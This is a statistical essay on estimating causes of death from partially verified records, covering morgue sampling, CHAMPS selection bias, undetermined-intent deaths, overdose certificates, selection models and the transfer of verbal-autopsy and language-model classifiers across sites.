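About 10% of the infected people in this round had been diagnosed while alive. *Using mortuary and burial data to place COVID-19 in Lusaka, Zambia* later estimated 3,212 excess deaths in the city in 2020, an 18.5% increase. It found that this increase and the morgue results were consistent with the effects of COVID-19 elsewhere, so Zambia's low official figures need no special explanation.

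Random sampling corrects the bias in which deaths are verified, but it doesn't improve the quality of the verification. Gill and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the infected adults for whom they had enough information had probably died of something else. They suspected that the virus was usually incidental in children. Johns Hopkins raises the same doubt about the first round, which took place in a city where tuberculosis and HIV are common. Tembo, Maluzi and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 in Africa*, also note that the team changed its laboratory test partway through.

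According to Tembo and colleagues, Zambian policy from the start of the pandemic was to test every dead person. *COVID-19 mortality sentinel surveillance at a tertiary referral hospital in Lusaka, Zambia* describes a programme in which the health authorities tested far more people than the sampling team did at the same morgue, but kit shortages caused unplanned changes in the chance of being tested. When kits are short, testing a planned fraction of the dead all year gives a more reliable figure than testing everyone until the kits run out.

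### Refusals, burials and money

Random selection decides which families are asked, but families can refuse. The Lusaka team reported about 90% consent (Medical Xpress, 2021), while Johns Hopkins gives about 99% for the first round. If 10% refuse and 32% of the others had the virus, the true share among everyone approached is between 29% and 39%, depending on how common the virus was among the refusals. In general, the range is as wide as the share of refusals. Half the families declined in the Malawian study of tissue sampling, so the range there would be 50 percentage points wide, and random selection would have achieved little unless refusal is unrelated to the cause.

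Random selection leaves out deaths that never come to anyone's attention. In Lusaka, the fifth of the dead who bypass the morgue had no chance of being selected. The share of the city's dead who had the virus would be 26% if none of this group had it and 46% if all of them did. The real range is surely narrower, but the sample provides no evidence of that.

Tests on the body must also be done before burial. The Lusaka team accepted only people who had died within 48 hours, and tissue sampling allows even less time. Staff therefore have to choose at random whether to verify a death on the day they hear of it, and travel to homes far from any clinic. Physician review has no such deadline, because a service can sample interviews already on file. However, its results are less certain, since physicians often disagree.

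Verifying the sample takes time or money. At Morrison and colleagues' prices, tissue sampling for the 70 unflagged deaths in the malaria example would cost $43,000 to $72,000, and the 210 needed to halve the standard error would cost $128,000 to $216,000. A rural doctor who can review three or four interviews a week would need about five months to review the interviews for the 70 deaths.

A small random sample may include few or no deaths from a rare cause. If a disease causes 1% of deaths, a simple random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, and staff would have to verify about 2,000 deaths to find 20. Oversampling the deaths that a program flags helps only with the cases the program recognises.

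Outbreaks can change faster than a sampling plan can track. In Lusaka, the virus was present in 92% of the dead at the January 2021 peak and 84% in June, compared with 32% over the whole half-year. The team enrolled about 43 people a week, so even an ordinary week's figure would have been uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Surveillance also stopped for three months from October 2020 while the team waited for its next grant, and a new wave was under way when it resumed. The team had started quickly in 2020 only because it was already swabbing infants at the morgue for two other infections.

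A sampling plan can change during an outbreak and remain valid. Kluger and Bates (2026) prove this in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* for samples drawn in several waves, where each wave's selection rates depend on the results of earlier waves. For example, a service could verify one death in ten in the first month, notice an unexpected cluster among young men with a fever, and verify half of the deaths in that group in the second month. The investigators have to record the new rates before drawing the sample, and keep the chance of selection for every other kind of death above a fixed minimum.

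## Does the cause itself affect who gets verified?

The four approaches rest on different assumptions about whether the cause affects who gets verified. Modelling the verification mechanism works only if the cause has no effect once the analyst has accounted for everything recorded. Correcting a program's counts with its error rates can still work if the cause does have an effect. Training on hospitals that tested nearly everyone and verifying a random sample are both meant to avoid the need for an assumption.

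### Why verified records cannot settle it

The verified deaths are consistent with many verification ratios, because the ratio also depends on the causes of the unverified deaths. In the district, staff verified 360 of the 500 deaths among the young and found the disease in 40. If the disease caused 60 of the 140 unverified deaths, staff verified 40% of disease deaths and 80% of the others. If it caused 16, they verified about 72% of each.

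Evidence on whether the cause of death affects verification has to come from outside the verified records. It can be indirect, such as the ages of people whose deaths went unverified, or direct, such as a laboratory result on file at another office.

### Selection into the CHAMPS network

Vyas, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *Major Causes of Perinatal and Paediatric Mortality in Sub‐Saharan Africa*, looked for indirect evidence in the CHAMPS network's data on stillbirths and deaths of children under five in 12 areas of seven countries between 2017 and 2020. Most of these areas have a register of all births and deaths, so the researchers could describe children whom CHAMPS never enrolled. Of 10,122 deaths, CHAMPS enrolled 5,847 and took tissue samples in 2,654.

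| | Never enrolled | Enrolled, not sampled | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in the community, outside a health facility | 54% | 37% | 11% |
| Stillborn or died within 28 days | 36% | 68% | 73% |
| Died aged one to five | 40% | 15% | 13% |
| Died of an infection, according to InterVA | 44% | 21% | 20% |
| Mother had no schooling | 28% | 25% | 17% |

Few of the losses were refusals. Staff asked 3,024 of the enrolled families for permission to take samples, and 2,707 agreed. Staff never asked the other 2,823 families, in most cases probably because they heard of the death too late.

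For each country and age group, Vyas and colleagues estimated the shares of deaths due to the five most common causes, first from the sampled deaths alone and then with weights that made the sample resemble all deaths, much as weighting by age did in the district. They considered weighting by six characteristics: age, season, place of death, the cause assigned by verbal autopsy, sex and the mother's education. They used a characteristic only if it was associated with both sampling and the cause being estimated, and if fewer than 20% of its values were missing in each comparison. They used at most two for any estimate.

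Within age groups, only 5 of 265 estimates met these criteria, and none changed much. Adjusting for season moved the share of newborn deaths in Kenya involving asphyxia, or lack of oxygen, from 34.0% to 35.5%. Adjusting for place moved prematurity's share in South Africa from 62.2% to 61.6%. Of 65 similar estimates for maternal conditions that contributed to a death, 4 met the criteria. The largest change was for umbilical cord complications in Kenyan stillbirths, which rose from 7.5% to 10.7%, although the intervals overlap.

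With all ages combined, 28 of 34 estimates needed adjustment for age, and 15 of those also needed adjustment for place of death. The changes ranged from a fall of 34 percentage points to a rise of 44, when the estimate for sepsis in Ethiopia went from 9.0% to 52.7% of deaths. Adjustment can change the pooled estimates this much because most of the sampled children were newborn or stillborn, while most of the children CHAMPS never enrolled were older.

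### How much the CHAMPS result rules out

Vyas and colleagues conclude that "Selection bias is not a concern in the CHAMPS Network", provided that analysts separate the age groups or adjust for age. The best argument for this is that place of death strongly affected who was sampled but hardly changed the shares within an age group. Weaker influences may have changed them even less.

However, the test could easily have missed a difference. The study sampled 299 deaths in the community, an average of 11 for each combination of country and age group, compared with an average of 84 in health facilities. If a cause accounted for 40% of deaths in the community and 20% in health facilities, a comparison of 11 deaths with 84 would miss the difference more than half the time. No estimate for infants or older children, the groups with the fewest sampled deaths, met the conditions for adjustment.

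The Ethiopian figure shows how heavily the pooled estimates can depend on a few records. CHAMPS sampled 173 of about 1,550 deaths there. About 15 of the sampled deaths (9.0%) involved sepsis, while the estimate for all deaths is 52.7%, or about 800, so each of the 15 represents more than 50 others. An estimate based on so few records should have a wide interval, but the published one runs from 50.5% to 54.9%. That is narrower than the raw estimate's interval and about as narrow as if experts had established the cause of 1,400 deaths.

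The mother's education was unknown for 54% of all deaths and 75% of the sampled ones. Better-educated mothers were overrepresented in the sample, but Vyas and colleagues did not adjust any cause of death for education. In countries without complete registers, such as Mali and Sierra Leone, they weighted the sample to match only the enrolled deaths, so the weighting could not correct for which deaths were enrolled.

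None of these adjustments tests whether the cause of death itself affected who was verified. Vyas and colleagues list missing at random among their assumptions. The verbal autopsies come closest to a direct check. Among enrolled families, InterVA attributed about the same share of deaths to infection whether or not staff took samples, which is reassuring. The share was higher among children never enrolled, but this may only reflect their ages, and just 940 of those 4,380 deaths had a verbal autopsy result. However, similar programs recognised at most 22% of newborn sepsis deaths in CHAMPS, so InterVA could easily miss a shortage of sepsis in the sample.

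The cause of death could plausibly affect who gets verified. Mandomando and colleagues describe a belief in Quelimane that strangers enter huts at night to suck people's blood, and report that rumours and distrust had reduced the use of HIV services there. If the same families also refuse tissue sampling, the sample will contain too few HIV deaths, even among children of the same age. This could happen even if few families refuse. If a disease caused a fifth of deaths and accounted for every refusal, a refusal rate of 10% would produce a verification ratio of one half.

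Even a much milder effect would change the estimate more than the published adjustments did. With a verification ratio of 0.8, the share of Kenyan newborn deaths involving asphyxia would be 41% instead of 35.5%, a change more than three times as large as the adjustment for season.

### Deaths of undetermined intent

The cause of death is more likely to affect who gets verified when someone has a reason not to record it. If officials cannot tell whether an injury or poisoning was an accident, a suicide or a homicide, they can record the death as an event of "undetermined intent". Russia did so for 521,000 deaths between 2000 and 2011, or 15% of all deaths from external causes such as injuries and poisoning.

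Andreev, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2015), in *A method for reclassifying cause of death*, trained a model on about 2.4 million Russian deaths with a known intent. The model used ten characteristics, including the type of injury, the place of death and whether the person was drunk, and it classified 84.5% of the known deaths correctly. The researchers then applied it to deaths of undetermined intent and used its errors on the known deaths to correct the totals.

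| | Deaths with known intent | Undetermined deaths, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents other than transport accidents | 62% | 48% |
| Suicides | 23% | 16% |
| Homicides | 16% | 36% |

Adding the reclassified deaths raised Russia's homicide rate for 2011 from 11.1 to 20.0 per 100,000 people. The correction assumes that when the model classifies a death as a homicide, it is right equally often for known and undetermined deaths. Begg and Greenes made the same assumption about medical tests. The assumption fails if officials hide homicides on purpose, which Andreev and colleagues raise as a possibility.

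This matters for men in their data who died of a head injury. Among the 47,000 whose deaths had a known intent, 51% were homicide victims, and the ten characteristics could not distinguish them from the accident victims. If officials had left 15% of such accidents undetermined but 30% of such homicides, 72% of the undetermined deaths in this group would be homicides, and the model could not detect this.

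Suicide raises the same problem. *Autopsy rates and the misclassification of suicide and accident deaths*, a 2024 study, points out that judging intent in drug deaths depends heavily on suicide notes, which are often absent. According to *Method overtness, forensic autopsy, and the evidentiary suicide note*, American investigators probably find suicides by poisoning much harder to establish than those by shooting or hanging. An analyst can adjust for the method because it is on the death certificate, but adjusting for a family's shame or an investigator's reluctance is much harder.

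Better records may not be enough to show how many deaths of undetermined intent were suicides. *Suicide or undetermined intent?* linked Swedish deaths to national registers of education, marital status, psychiatric care and earlier hospital stays for self-harm. Recorded suicides and undetermined deaths differed in many of these respects, but the researchers could not say what share of the undetermined deaths were suicides. They doubt it can be done elsewhere if it is impossible with Swedish registers.

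### Overdose deaths with no drug named

Toxicology results can sometimes identify the drug involved in an overdose death when the death certificate does not. *Identifying unreported opioid deaths through toxicology data and vital records linkage* (Lowder, Ray and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,238 accidental poisoning deaths in Marion County, Indiana. The death certificates did not specify a substance in 57.7% of cases, and toxicology results showed an opioid in 86.8% of those cases.

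| Treatment of deaths with no substance named | Share of all deaths involving opioids |
|---|---|
| Counted as not involving opioids | 34% |
| Left out | 81% |
| Looked up in toxicology results | 86% |

Counting deaths with no named substance as negatives produced a very large error, while leaving them out produced a small one. The figures imply a verification ratio of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so certifiers were somewhat less likely to name a substance when an opioid was involved. Some of this gap may arise because a laboratory detects any opioid in the body, while a certifier lists the drugs thought to have contributed to the death. The comparison also doesn't adjust for age or other characteristics, which might explain part of the difference.

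In the United States, death certificates named at least one drug in 75.8% of the 41,502 drug poisoning deaths in 2012. In *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, Ruhm (2016) estimated what the other certificates would have shown. He modelled the chance that a certificate mentioned a given drug from the person's characteristics, the region and the share of the county's certificates that named any drug, then predicted the result if that share were 100% in every county.

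Prescription opioids appeared on 38.6% of all certificates, or 51% of those that named a drug. Ruhm estimated that they were involved in 54.3% of the deaths, which implies that they were involved in about 65% of the deaths where the certificate named no drug. As in Marion County, opioids were more common in these deaths than in those with a named drug. Ruhm later raised the estimate of deaths from all opioids in 2015 from 33,091 to about 39,999.

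Local practice accounts for much of the undercount. A correction by Andrew Boslett and colleagues more than doubled the opioid death counts in Alabama, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, according to Scientific American. All five are among the ten states where Ruhm found death certificates least likely to name a drug.

### Trying several verification ratios

When the cause may have affected verification, an analyst can repeat the estimate with several assumed verification ratios. For the district, the analyst would divide the odds of the cause among verified deaths in each age group by each ratio, then average the results for the two age groups.

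| Assumed verification ratio | Young | Old | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 48% | 31% |
| 1 | 11% | 43% | 27% |
| 1.25 | 9% | 38% | 23% |
| 2 | 6% | 27% | 17% |

The last row cannot be quite right, because a share of 6% means 29 disease deaths among the young, and staff verified 40. Since they verified most of the young deaths, the ratio among the young cannot exceed about 1.4, and with that limit the last estimate becomes 18%. The records therefore rule out some extreme ratios but don't show which of the moderate ones is correct.

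This analysis takes very little work, but someone has to decide which ratios are plausible. Evidence from a similar service helps. If the ratio were 0.7 to 0.8, as in Marion County, the estimate would be 31% to 33%. The analyst can also start from the decision that depends on the estimate. If the ministry would fund a programme for any disease that causes at least a third of deaths, the analyst only needs to know whether the ratio could be as low as 0.7. Doctors and interviewers may be able to judge that even if they cannot give an exact ratio.

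In Zhu and Li's simulation, the cause lowered the odds of verification by up to 55%. Their results suggest adjusting for age and month before trying different ratios, so that the ratio has to account only for unrecorded influences.

### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds can be calculated without a ratio. The district has 70 verified disease deaths and 570 unverified deaths. The disease would account for 7% of all deaths if it caused none of the 570, and 64% if it caused all of them. As with refusals in a random sample, the range is as wide as the share of deaths without a verified cause. CHAMPS established a cause for 2,547 of 10,122 deaths, so without assumptions about the rest, the range for any of its causes would be about 75 percentage points wide.

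A weak assumption can narrow the range. If the service is confident that staff were no more likely to verify disease deaths than other deaths at the same age, the verification ratio is at most 1 and the share is between 27% and 64%.

Bounds are more useful when few labels are missing. Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad (2026), in *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths*, report that fentanyl's share of American overdose deaths rose from 38.9% in 2017 to 68.9% in 2023. Over the same years, the share of death certificates naming a drug or drug class rose from 87.7% to 96.0%, so better reporting could explain part of the increase. Even if fentanyl was involved in every 2017 death with no drug or class named, and in no such death in 2023, its share would have risen from 51.2% to 68.9%. This assumes that certificates naming some drugs did not leave fentanyl out.

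*Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA*, a July 2026 study, applied one side of this test. The researchers counted every overdose with no named drug as an opioid death, and their main results did not change. Because the results held in this worst case, the researchers did not need to know the verification ratio.

### Selection models

A selection model uses two linked equations, one for the cause of death and one for the chance of verification, and estimates how strongly the cause and verification are still related after accounting for everything recorded. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. A selection model works well only if some factor changes the chance of verification but is unrelated to the cause, such as a grant that pays for an extra physician in some villages.

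Suppose two villages each have 100 deaths of old people, 60 of them due to the disease. In the village without the extra physician, staff verify 12 disease deaths and 16 others, so the disease accounts for 43% of verified deaths. In the other village, they verify 48 disease deaths and 36 others, so the disease accounts for 57%. If age alone had guided the choice, the two shares would be about equal. The higher share where staff verified more deaths suggests that they tend to miss deaths from the disease. A straight line through the two shares, plotted against the fraction of deaths verified, reaches 61% when staff verify every death, close to the true 60%.

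The straight line is an assumption, and a different curve would give a different estimate. The estimate is safest when some places already verify nearly everyone, because the line then has to be extended only a short distance. Ruhm's method uses a similar idea and has this advantage, since 11 states named a drug on more than 89.6% of certificates in both 1999 and 2012.

He also has to assume that counties with different reporting habits have similar drug problems after adjusting for people's characteristics and region. This is doubtful because, between 1999 and 2012, the rate of drug poisoning deaths nearly tripled in the states that named drugs least often but less than doubled in those that named them most often. If the drugs also differed, part of his correction would be wrong.

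Without an outside influence like the extra physician, a selection model's results depend almost entirely on its mathematical form, as in Arifin and Yusof's analysis of heart scans. The model is cheap because it requires no fieldwork, but the verified records cannot show whether its form is right.

### Following up a sample of unverified deaths

A service can replace much of this guesswork by verifying a random sample of the deaths it missed. If staff in the district verified a random 57 of the 570 unverified deaths, they would find about 33 due to the disease. Multiplying that by ten and adding the 70 disease deaths already verified gives 400, or 40% of all deaths, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

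If the sample includes enough deaths in each age group, the service can also use it to measure the verification ratio. It could then use that ratio to correct the next year's figures, as long as staff keep choosing which deaths to verify in the same way.

The cost of verification depends on what information survives. Toxicology results may already be on file, as in Marion County. Researchers can also reread old case files. *Accidents and undetermined deaths* (Tøllefsen, Thiblin and colleagues, 2016) re-evaluated nationwide samples of these deaths in the Scandinavian countries. For deaths at home, staff usually have to interview the family. At the prices in the Indian and Mozambican studies, 57 interviews would cost between about $700 and $19,000.

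Staff will not get an answer for every death. If they got none for 19 of the 57, those 19 would represent 190 deaths in the district, and the worst-case bounds would be 19 percentage points wide instead of 57, before adding the margin of error. A follow-up of children whom CHAMPS missed would also have to rely on interviews, which are poor at detecting newborn sepsis.

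## Does a model carry over from verified to unverified people?

A model trained on verified deaths can be wrong about unverified ones even when the cause of death has no effect on who gets verified. For example, a hospital might verify every death on its wards, but its patients may differ from people who die at home in what kills them, how they fall ill and who describes their symptoms.

### Three reasons for failure

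Suppose malaria causes 20% of the deaths in a hospital and, as in the earlier examples, 80% of people who die of malaria have a fever, compared with 20% of those who die of other causes. A model trained there gives a 50% probability of malaria with a fever and 6% without one. A health service then uses the model on deaths at home.

The mix of people may be different among unverified people. Malaria may be more common, or more people may have had a fever. The same disease may also produce different signs. As King and Lu warned, patients in hospital may live long enough to develop more symptoms, so perhaps only half of the people who die of malaria at home have a fever. Or the signs may be the same but interviewers may record them differently, for example by writing down only half of the fevers.

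The service can average the model's probabilities over all the deaths at home, or it can count every death with a fever as malaria and correct the total using the hospital's error rates.

| What differs at home | True malaria share | Averaging the probabilities | Correcting the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria causes half of all deaths | 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 64% of the dead had a fever, and a fever implies malaria as often as in hospital | 34% | 34% | 73% |
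| Only half of malaria deaths involve a fever | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Interviewers record half of all fevers | 20% | 13% | −7% |

If only the mix of people changes, one of the two methods still gives the right answer. Both fail if the signs of disease change, for example if malaria causes fever more or less often, or if interviewers record those signs differently. An analyst who sees only the interviews cannot easily tell these two problems apart, but training interviewers can help only with the second.

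### Verbal autopsies from six sites

The best-known tests use the reference collection behind SmartVA, which includes 7,841 adults who died in hospitals in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. In *Quantifying the Contributions of Training Data and Algorithm Logic*, Clark, Li and McCormick (2018) trained five versions of Tariff, InterVA and InSilicoVA on each of the collection's six sites in turn and tested them on every site. All five did best when the training and test deaths came from the same site.

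The pattern remained when Clark and colleagues redrew the test deaths 50 times with a random mix of causes. A difference in the mix of causes therefore did not explain it, so the link between symptoms and causes must have differed between sites.

But the same-site tests used the same deaths for training and testing, which makes any program look better than it is. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without those tests. On three of their four measures, the choice of training site still explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of program. This is good evidence that training data matter as much as the program. It is weaker evidence for their advice to train on deaths from the same population, because the tests that most directly support that advice are the ones that reused deaths.

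The result also helps explain why older rankings of these programs disagree. According to *Verbal Autopsy in Civil Registration and Vital Statistics* (2019), three large comparisons reached contradictory conclusions, and most comparisons do not separate the effect of a program's logic from the effect of the symptom information it uses.

### A model that lets sites differ

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies*, built a model that allows both the mix of causes and the signs of each cause to vary. It divides deaths from each cause among ten symptom profiles, a device that Zhu and Li later used for ages and months. The profiles are the same at every site, but their weights differ. For a new site with no verified deaths, the model assumes that

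weight of a profile at the new site = sum over known sites of (similarity to that site × weight of the profile there)

The model uses interviews from a new site to estimate how similar that site is to the others. When Li and colleagues treated Pemba Island in Tanzania as the new site, the model estimated that it was most similar to Dar es Salaam, the other Tanzanian site.

They left out each site in turn, trained on the other five and chose among 34 causes of death. The table compares one version of their model with InSilicoVA. The score for cause fractions is

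1 − (sum of the differences between estimated and true shares) / (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

where 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible result.

| Site left out | Single deaths correct, InSilicoVA | Single deaths correct, new model | Cause fractions, InSilicoVA | Cause fractions, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 23% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 33% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
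| Uttar Pradesh | 24% | 39% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Dar es Salaam | 27% | 33% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Bohol | 27% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Pemba | 28% | 47% | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Two other models that also allow symptoms to be related did about as well in this test. But five of the six sites had similar mixes of causes, so Li and colleagues made the test harder by resampling the deaths at each left-out site so that a few causes dominated. The two other models, which assume one mix of causes for all sites, then estimated cause fractions worse than InSilicoVA in more than half of the samples at four of the six sites. A version of the new model estimated them better than InSilicoVA in more than half of the samples at every site. A model can therefore do well in a new place just because the mix of causes there is similar to the mix in its training data.

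The symptoms reported for a given cause of death also varied between sites. Among deaths from "other non-communicable diseases", for instance, trouble breathing was reported less often in Dar es Salaam than elsewhere. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the category contained different diseases there or whether families reported the symptom differently.

When Li and colleagues revealed the verified causes of a random 30% of deaths at the new site, adding those deaths to the model gave the most accurate cause fractions at all six sites. Correcting the count with measured error rates helped less, because 34 causes require 1,122 separate error rates and 30% of the deaths at Pemba is only about 89 deaths from which to estimate them. When the causes were combined into broader groups, the correction sometimes did nearly as well as adding the deaths to the model.

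Everyone in the collection died in a health facility. These experiments therefore show how well a model carries over from one country's hospitals to another's, but not how well it carries over from hospital deaths to deaths at home in the same area.

### Adjusting a program without verified deaths

*Calibration of answer probabilities in verbal autopsies by internal consistency* (Liley, Higgins and Cowan, 2025) shows that a service with no verified deaths cannot adjust a program's symptom probabilities using its interviews alone, even if it knows the true cause fractions. It needs a further assumption, because very different sets of probabilities can fit the same interviews.

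Liley and colleagues assume that the questions fall into separate blocks and that, for a given cause, answers in one block are independent of answers in another. The method needs at least three blocks, each at least as large as the list of causes. It worked well on simulated interviews, and they suggest using it to pick out the numbers that physicians should check first.

A new questionnaire can cause the same problem as a new place, because it changes how signs are recorded. WHO considerably changed its questionnaire in 2022. A program for the new version exists, but Liley and colleagues report that nobody has validated it, because physicians have not coded any interviews in the new format.

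### Language models as readers

Language models read the family's account and do not depend on a fixed table of symptom probabilities. In the LAVA study, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the questionnaire answers, the account, the site and the person's age and sex. It named the right cause of death for 48.6% of adults. Leaving out a site is a weaker test for GPT-5 than for the other programs, because GPT-5 did not learn from the other five sites.

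GPT-5's raw answers gave better cause fractions than the model of Li and colleagues at some sites and worse ones at others. GPT-5 ranks up to five causes for each death. Chen and colleagues then adjusted its answers by giving each rank a weight, which they chose to bring the predicted mix of causes as close as possible to the mix at the five training sites.

| Site left out (adults) | GPT-5 | GPT-5, adjusted | Model of Li and colleagues |
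|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bohol | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Dar es Salaam | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Mexico City | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Pemba | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The adjustment improved the estimates at the five sites with similar mixes of causes but worsened the estimate in Pemba, where the mix was different. It moves every estimate towards the training sites, so it is least useful in unusual populations, where a service most needs help.

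Recording also varied widely between sites, with accounts averaging 175 words in Bohol and 12 in Dar es Salaam. Among adults, GPT-5 recognised 87% of cirrhosis deaths and 73% of tuberculosis deaths in Bohol, compared with 30% and 35% in Dar es Salaam. Across all sites, accuracy rose from 49% for accounts under 250 characters to 63% for those over 1,000. Length does not fully explain the differences, since GPT-5 recognised 83% of tuberculosis deaths in Pemba, where accounts averaged 16 words.

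Models look much more accurate when they are trained and tested in one place. *Performance evaluation of machine learning and Computer Coded Verbal Autopsy (CCVA) algorithms* (Mapundu, Kabudula and colleagues, 2022) reports 96% accuracy with training and test deaths both from Agincourt, a rural area of South Africa. The study used 12 groups of causes instead of 34. Physicians had assigned the reference causes after reading the same interviews the programs used, so the programs only had to learn how those physicians interpreted them.

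*Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a more independent standard. It compared the causes of death assigned by GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, with those that expert panels in the CHAMPS network had established from tissue samples in six African countries. Malaria had caused 130 of the 862 deaths among children aged one month to under five years. GPT-4o identified 60 of the malaria deaths (46%), InSilicoVA 39 and InterVA 30. GPT-4o scored 0.36 for cause fractions, and the other two scored less than 0.1.

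GPT-4o's published specificity of 97% makes its false alarms look rarer than they were. Only 37% of the deaths it attributed to malaria were actually caused by malaria, which implies about 102 false alarms. That number fits a specificity of 97% only if the calculation includes the 2,267 newborn and stillborn children, none of whom died of malaria. If all the false alarms were among the older children, the specificity for them was about 86%. GPT-4o would then have attributed 162 deaths to malaria when the true number was 130, an overcount of a quarter, even though it missed more than half of the true cases.

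GPT-5 scored 0.90 for cause fractions in Sierra Leone, where Wen and colleagues compared it with physicians. GPT-4o scored lower in the CHAMPS test, probably in part because GPT-5 is a better model. But the physicians in Sierra Leone relied on the same interviews as GPT-5, so a family's mistake could mislead both, whereas the tissue samples used in CHAMPS do not depend on what families remember. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the original accounts were unavailable and the researchers wrote substitutes from the questionnaire answers.

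Since CHAMPS samples few deaths outside health facilities, even this test provides little evidence about deaths at home. It also does not remove the need for local verification. Wen and colleagues found that the GPT models sometimes assigned different causes when rerun on the same record. This random variation largely averages out in a count, but a new version of a model may make different errors, so a service that corrects its counts would have to measure the error rates again.

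### A symptom app and people without tests

The same question arose in infection surveillance in spring 2020, when few people could get a COVID-19 test. *Real-time tracking of self-reported symptoms to predict potential COVID-19* (Menni, Valdes and colleagues, 2020) used symptom reports that 2.6 million people in the UK and the US had entered in a phone app. Of the 18,401 who had taken a test, 7,178 tested positive. Loss of smell and taste was reported by 65% of those who tested positive and 22% of those who tested negative.

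Their model combined this symptom with fatigue, persistent cough and loss of appetite. They applied it to the 805,753 users who had reported symptoms, and it predicted that 140,312 of them (17.4%) were probably infected.

A difference in infection rate between tested and untested people could by itself make such a prediction wrong. Among tested users who had lost their sense of smell and taste, 66% were infected. If 10% of untested users were infected, and the symptom was as common among both the infected and the uninfected as it was in the same groups of tested users, 25% of untested users with the symptom would be infected.

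The model's error rates show that tested users differed from other app users in more than the share infected. *Optimizing the Acceptability, Adherence, and Inclusiveness of the COVID Radar Surveillance App* reports a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 78% for the model. With a false-alarm rate of 22%, the model would have flagged about 177,000 of the 805,753 users even if none had been infected, but it flagged only 140,312. Correcting the count with these error rates would give an infected share of minus 11%. Uninfected people who got a test must therefore have had the model's symptoms more often than other app users. This makes sense if people with worse symptoms were more likely to be tested.

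*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explains how such selection biases a model. It describes a simplified version of early British policy, in which health workers could get a test whatever their symptoms, while other people could get one only if their symptoms were severe enough for hospital.

Suppose there are 1,000 health workers and 1,000 other people, and 10% of each group are infected. Half of the infected people and 5% of the uninfected people have severe symptoms. All the health workers are tested, and 10% are positive. Among the other people, only the 95 with severe symptoms are tested, and 50 of them, or 53%, are positive. A model trained on these test results, with occupation but not symptom severity as an input, would predict a much lower risk of infection for health workers than for others.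 It would give the 905 untested people a 53% chance of infection, when only 5.5% of them are infected.

If the model's inputs also include whether each person had severe symptoms, the error disappears. The health workers without severe symptoms then show how common infection is among other people without them. The first approach works as intended here, but it depends on having tested some people with mild or no symptoms.

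Griffith and colleagues add that selection does less harm if it works the same way in the group a model is trained on and the group it is used on. A model trained on tested people in London should do well on tested people in north-east England if the rules for testing are the same, but it will do worse on people in general.

The strongest evidence for the app model is the timing of its predictions. According to *Rapid implementation of mobile technology for real-time epidemiology of COVID-19*, it predicted many infections in south Wales on 1 April 2020, and confirmed cases there peaked between 6 and 9 April. It continued to predict high levels before a second peak in the middle of the month. This suggests that the model could show where infections were rising, but checking whether 17.4% was the right level would require testing a random sample of users.

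Tested and untested people may also have reported their symptoms differently. Johns Hopkins' review of the paper urged caution partly because there was no information on whether people had reported their symptoms before or after their test. Someone who has just had a positive result may notice a faint loss of smell that an untested person would ignore.

### Coughs, voices and matched participants

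Researchers also hoped that a program could detect COVID-19 from a recording of a cough or voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested this with the UK Health Security Agency in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. The programs seemed accurate at first, but their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers compared infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms. The programs were no better than a simple symptom checker.

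An invented example shows how matching can reveal this. Suppose 80% of infected participants and 20% of uninfected participants have a cough. A program that detects only coughing would have an AUC of 0.80. If each infected participant is then matched with an uninfected one who has the same cough status, the program gives both members of every pair the same score, so its AUC falls to 0.50.

The original AUC of 0.80 is correct for those participants, but it depends on how they came to take part. In a winter when influenza gives 60% of uninfected people a cough, the same program would have an AUC of 0.60. As with verified deaths, testing the program on held-out participants would not reveal the problem.

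### What each approach can withstand

The four approaches respond differently to the three causes of failure.

| Approach | Different mix of people | Different signs for the same cause | Signs recorded differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model what decided verification | Works if the file shows how the groups differ | Works only if staff verified some deaths in each group | Works only if staff verified some records of each type |
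| Train where nearly everyone was tested | Works if the same details still imply the same chance of the disease | Fails | Fails |
| Correct counts with error rates | Works if only the mix of causes differs | Works if the verified deaths show the same signs as the unverified ones | Works if interviewers record both groups alike |
| Verify a random sample | Works | Works | Works if sampled families get the same interview |

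The first approach allows the signs of a disease to change with age or month, as they did for COVID-19 in Brazil, provided the model includes both age and month. It cannot adjust for a difference between hospital and home deaths if nobody verified a death at home.

The second approach is the most at risk of failing to carry over, because none of its training records come from the group it is applied to. Local infection trends can help account for a changing mix of causes, but they cannot show whether a coroner describes a death at home the same way a hospital doctor would.

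The third approach can still work when a program handles local symptoms poorly, but only if the verified deaths include people who died at home.

A random sample includes deaths at home, so it also measures the program's errors on those deaths. Fan and colleagues could therefore correct even programs that carried over badly to Uttar Pradesh. The sample can still understate the program's errors if interviewers know which deaths will be verified and question those families more carefully. A service can avoid this by drawing the sample after the interviews or, where tissue sampling leaves no time for that, by not telling interviewers which deaths were chosen.
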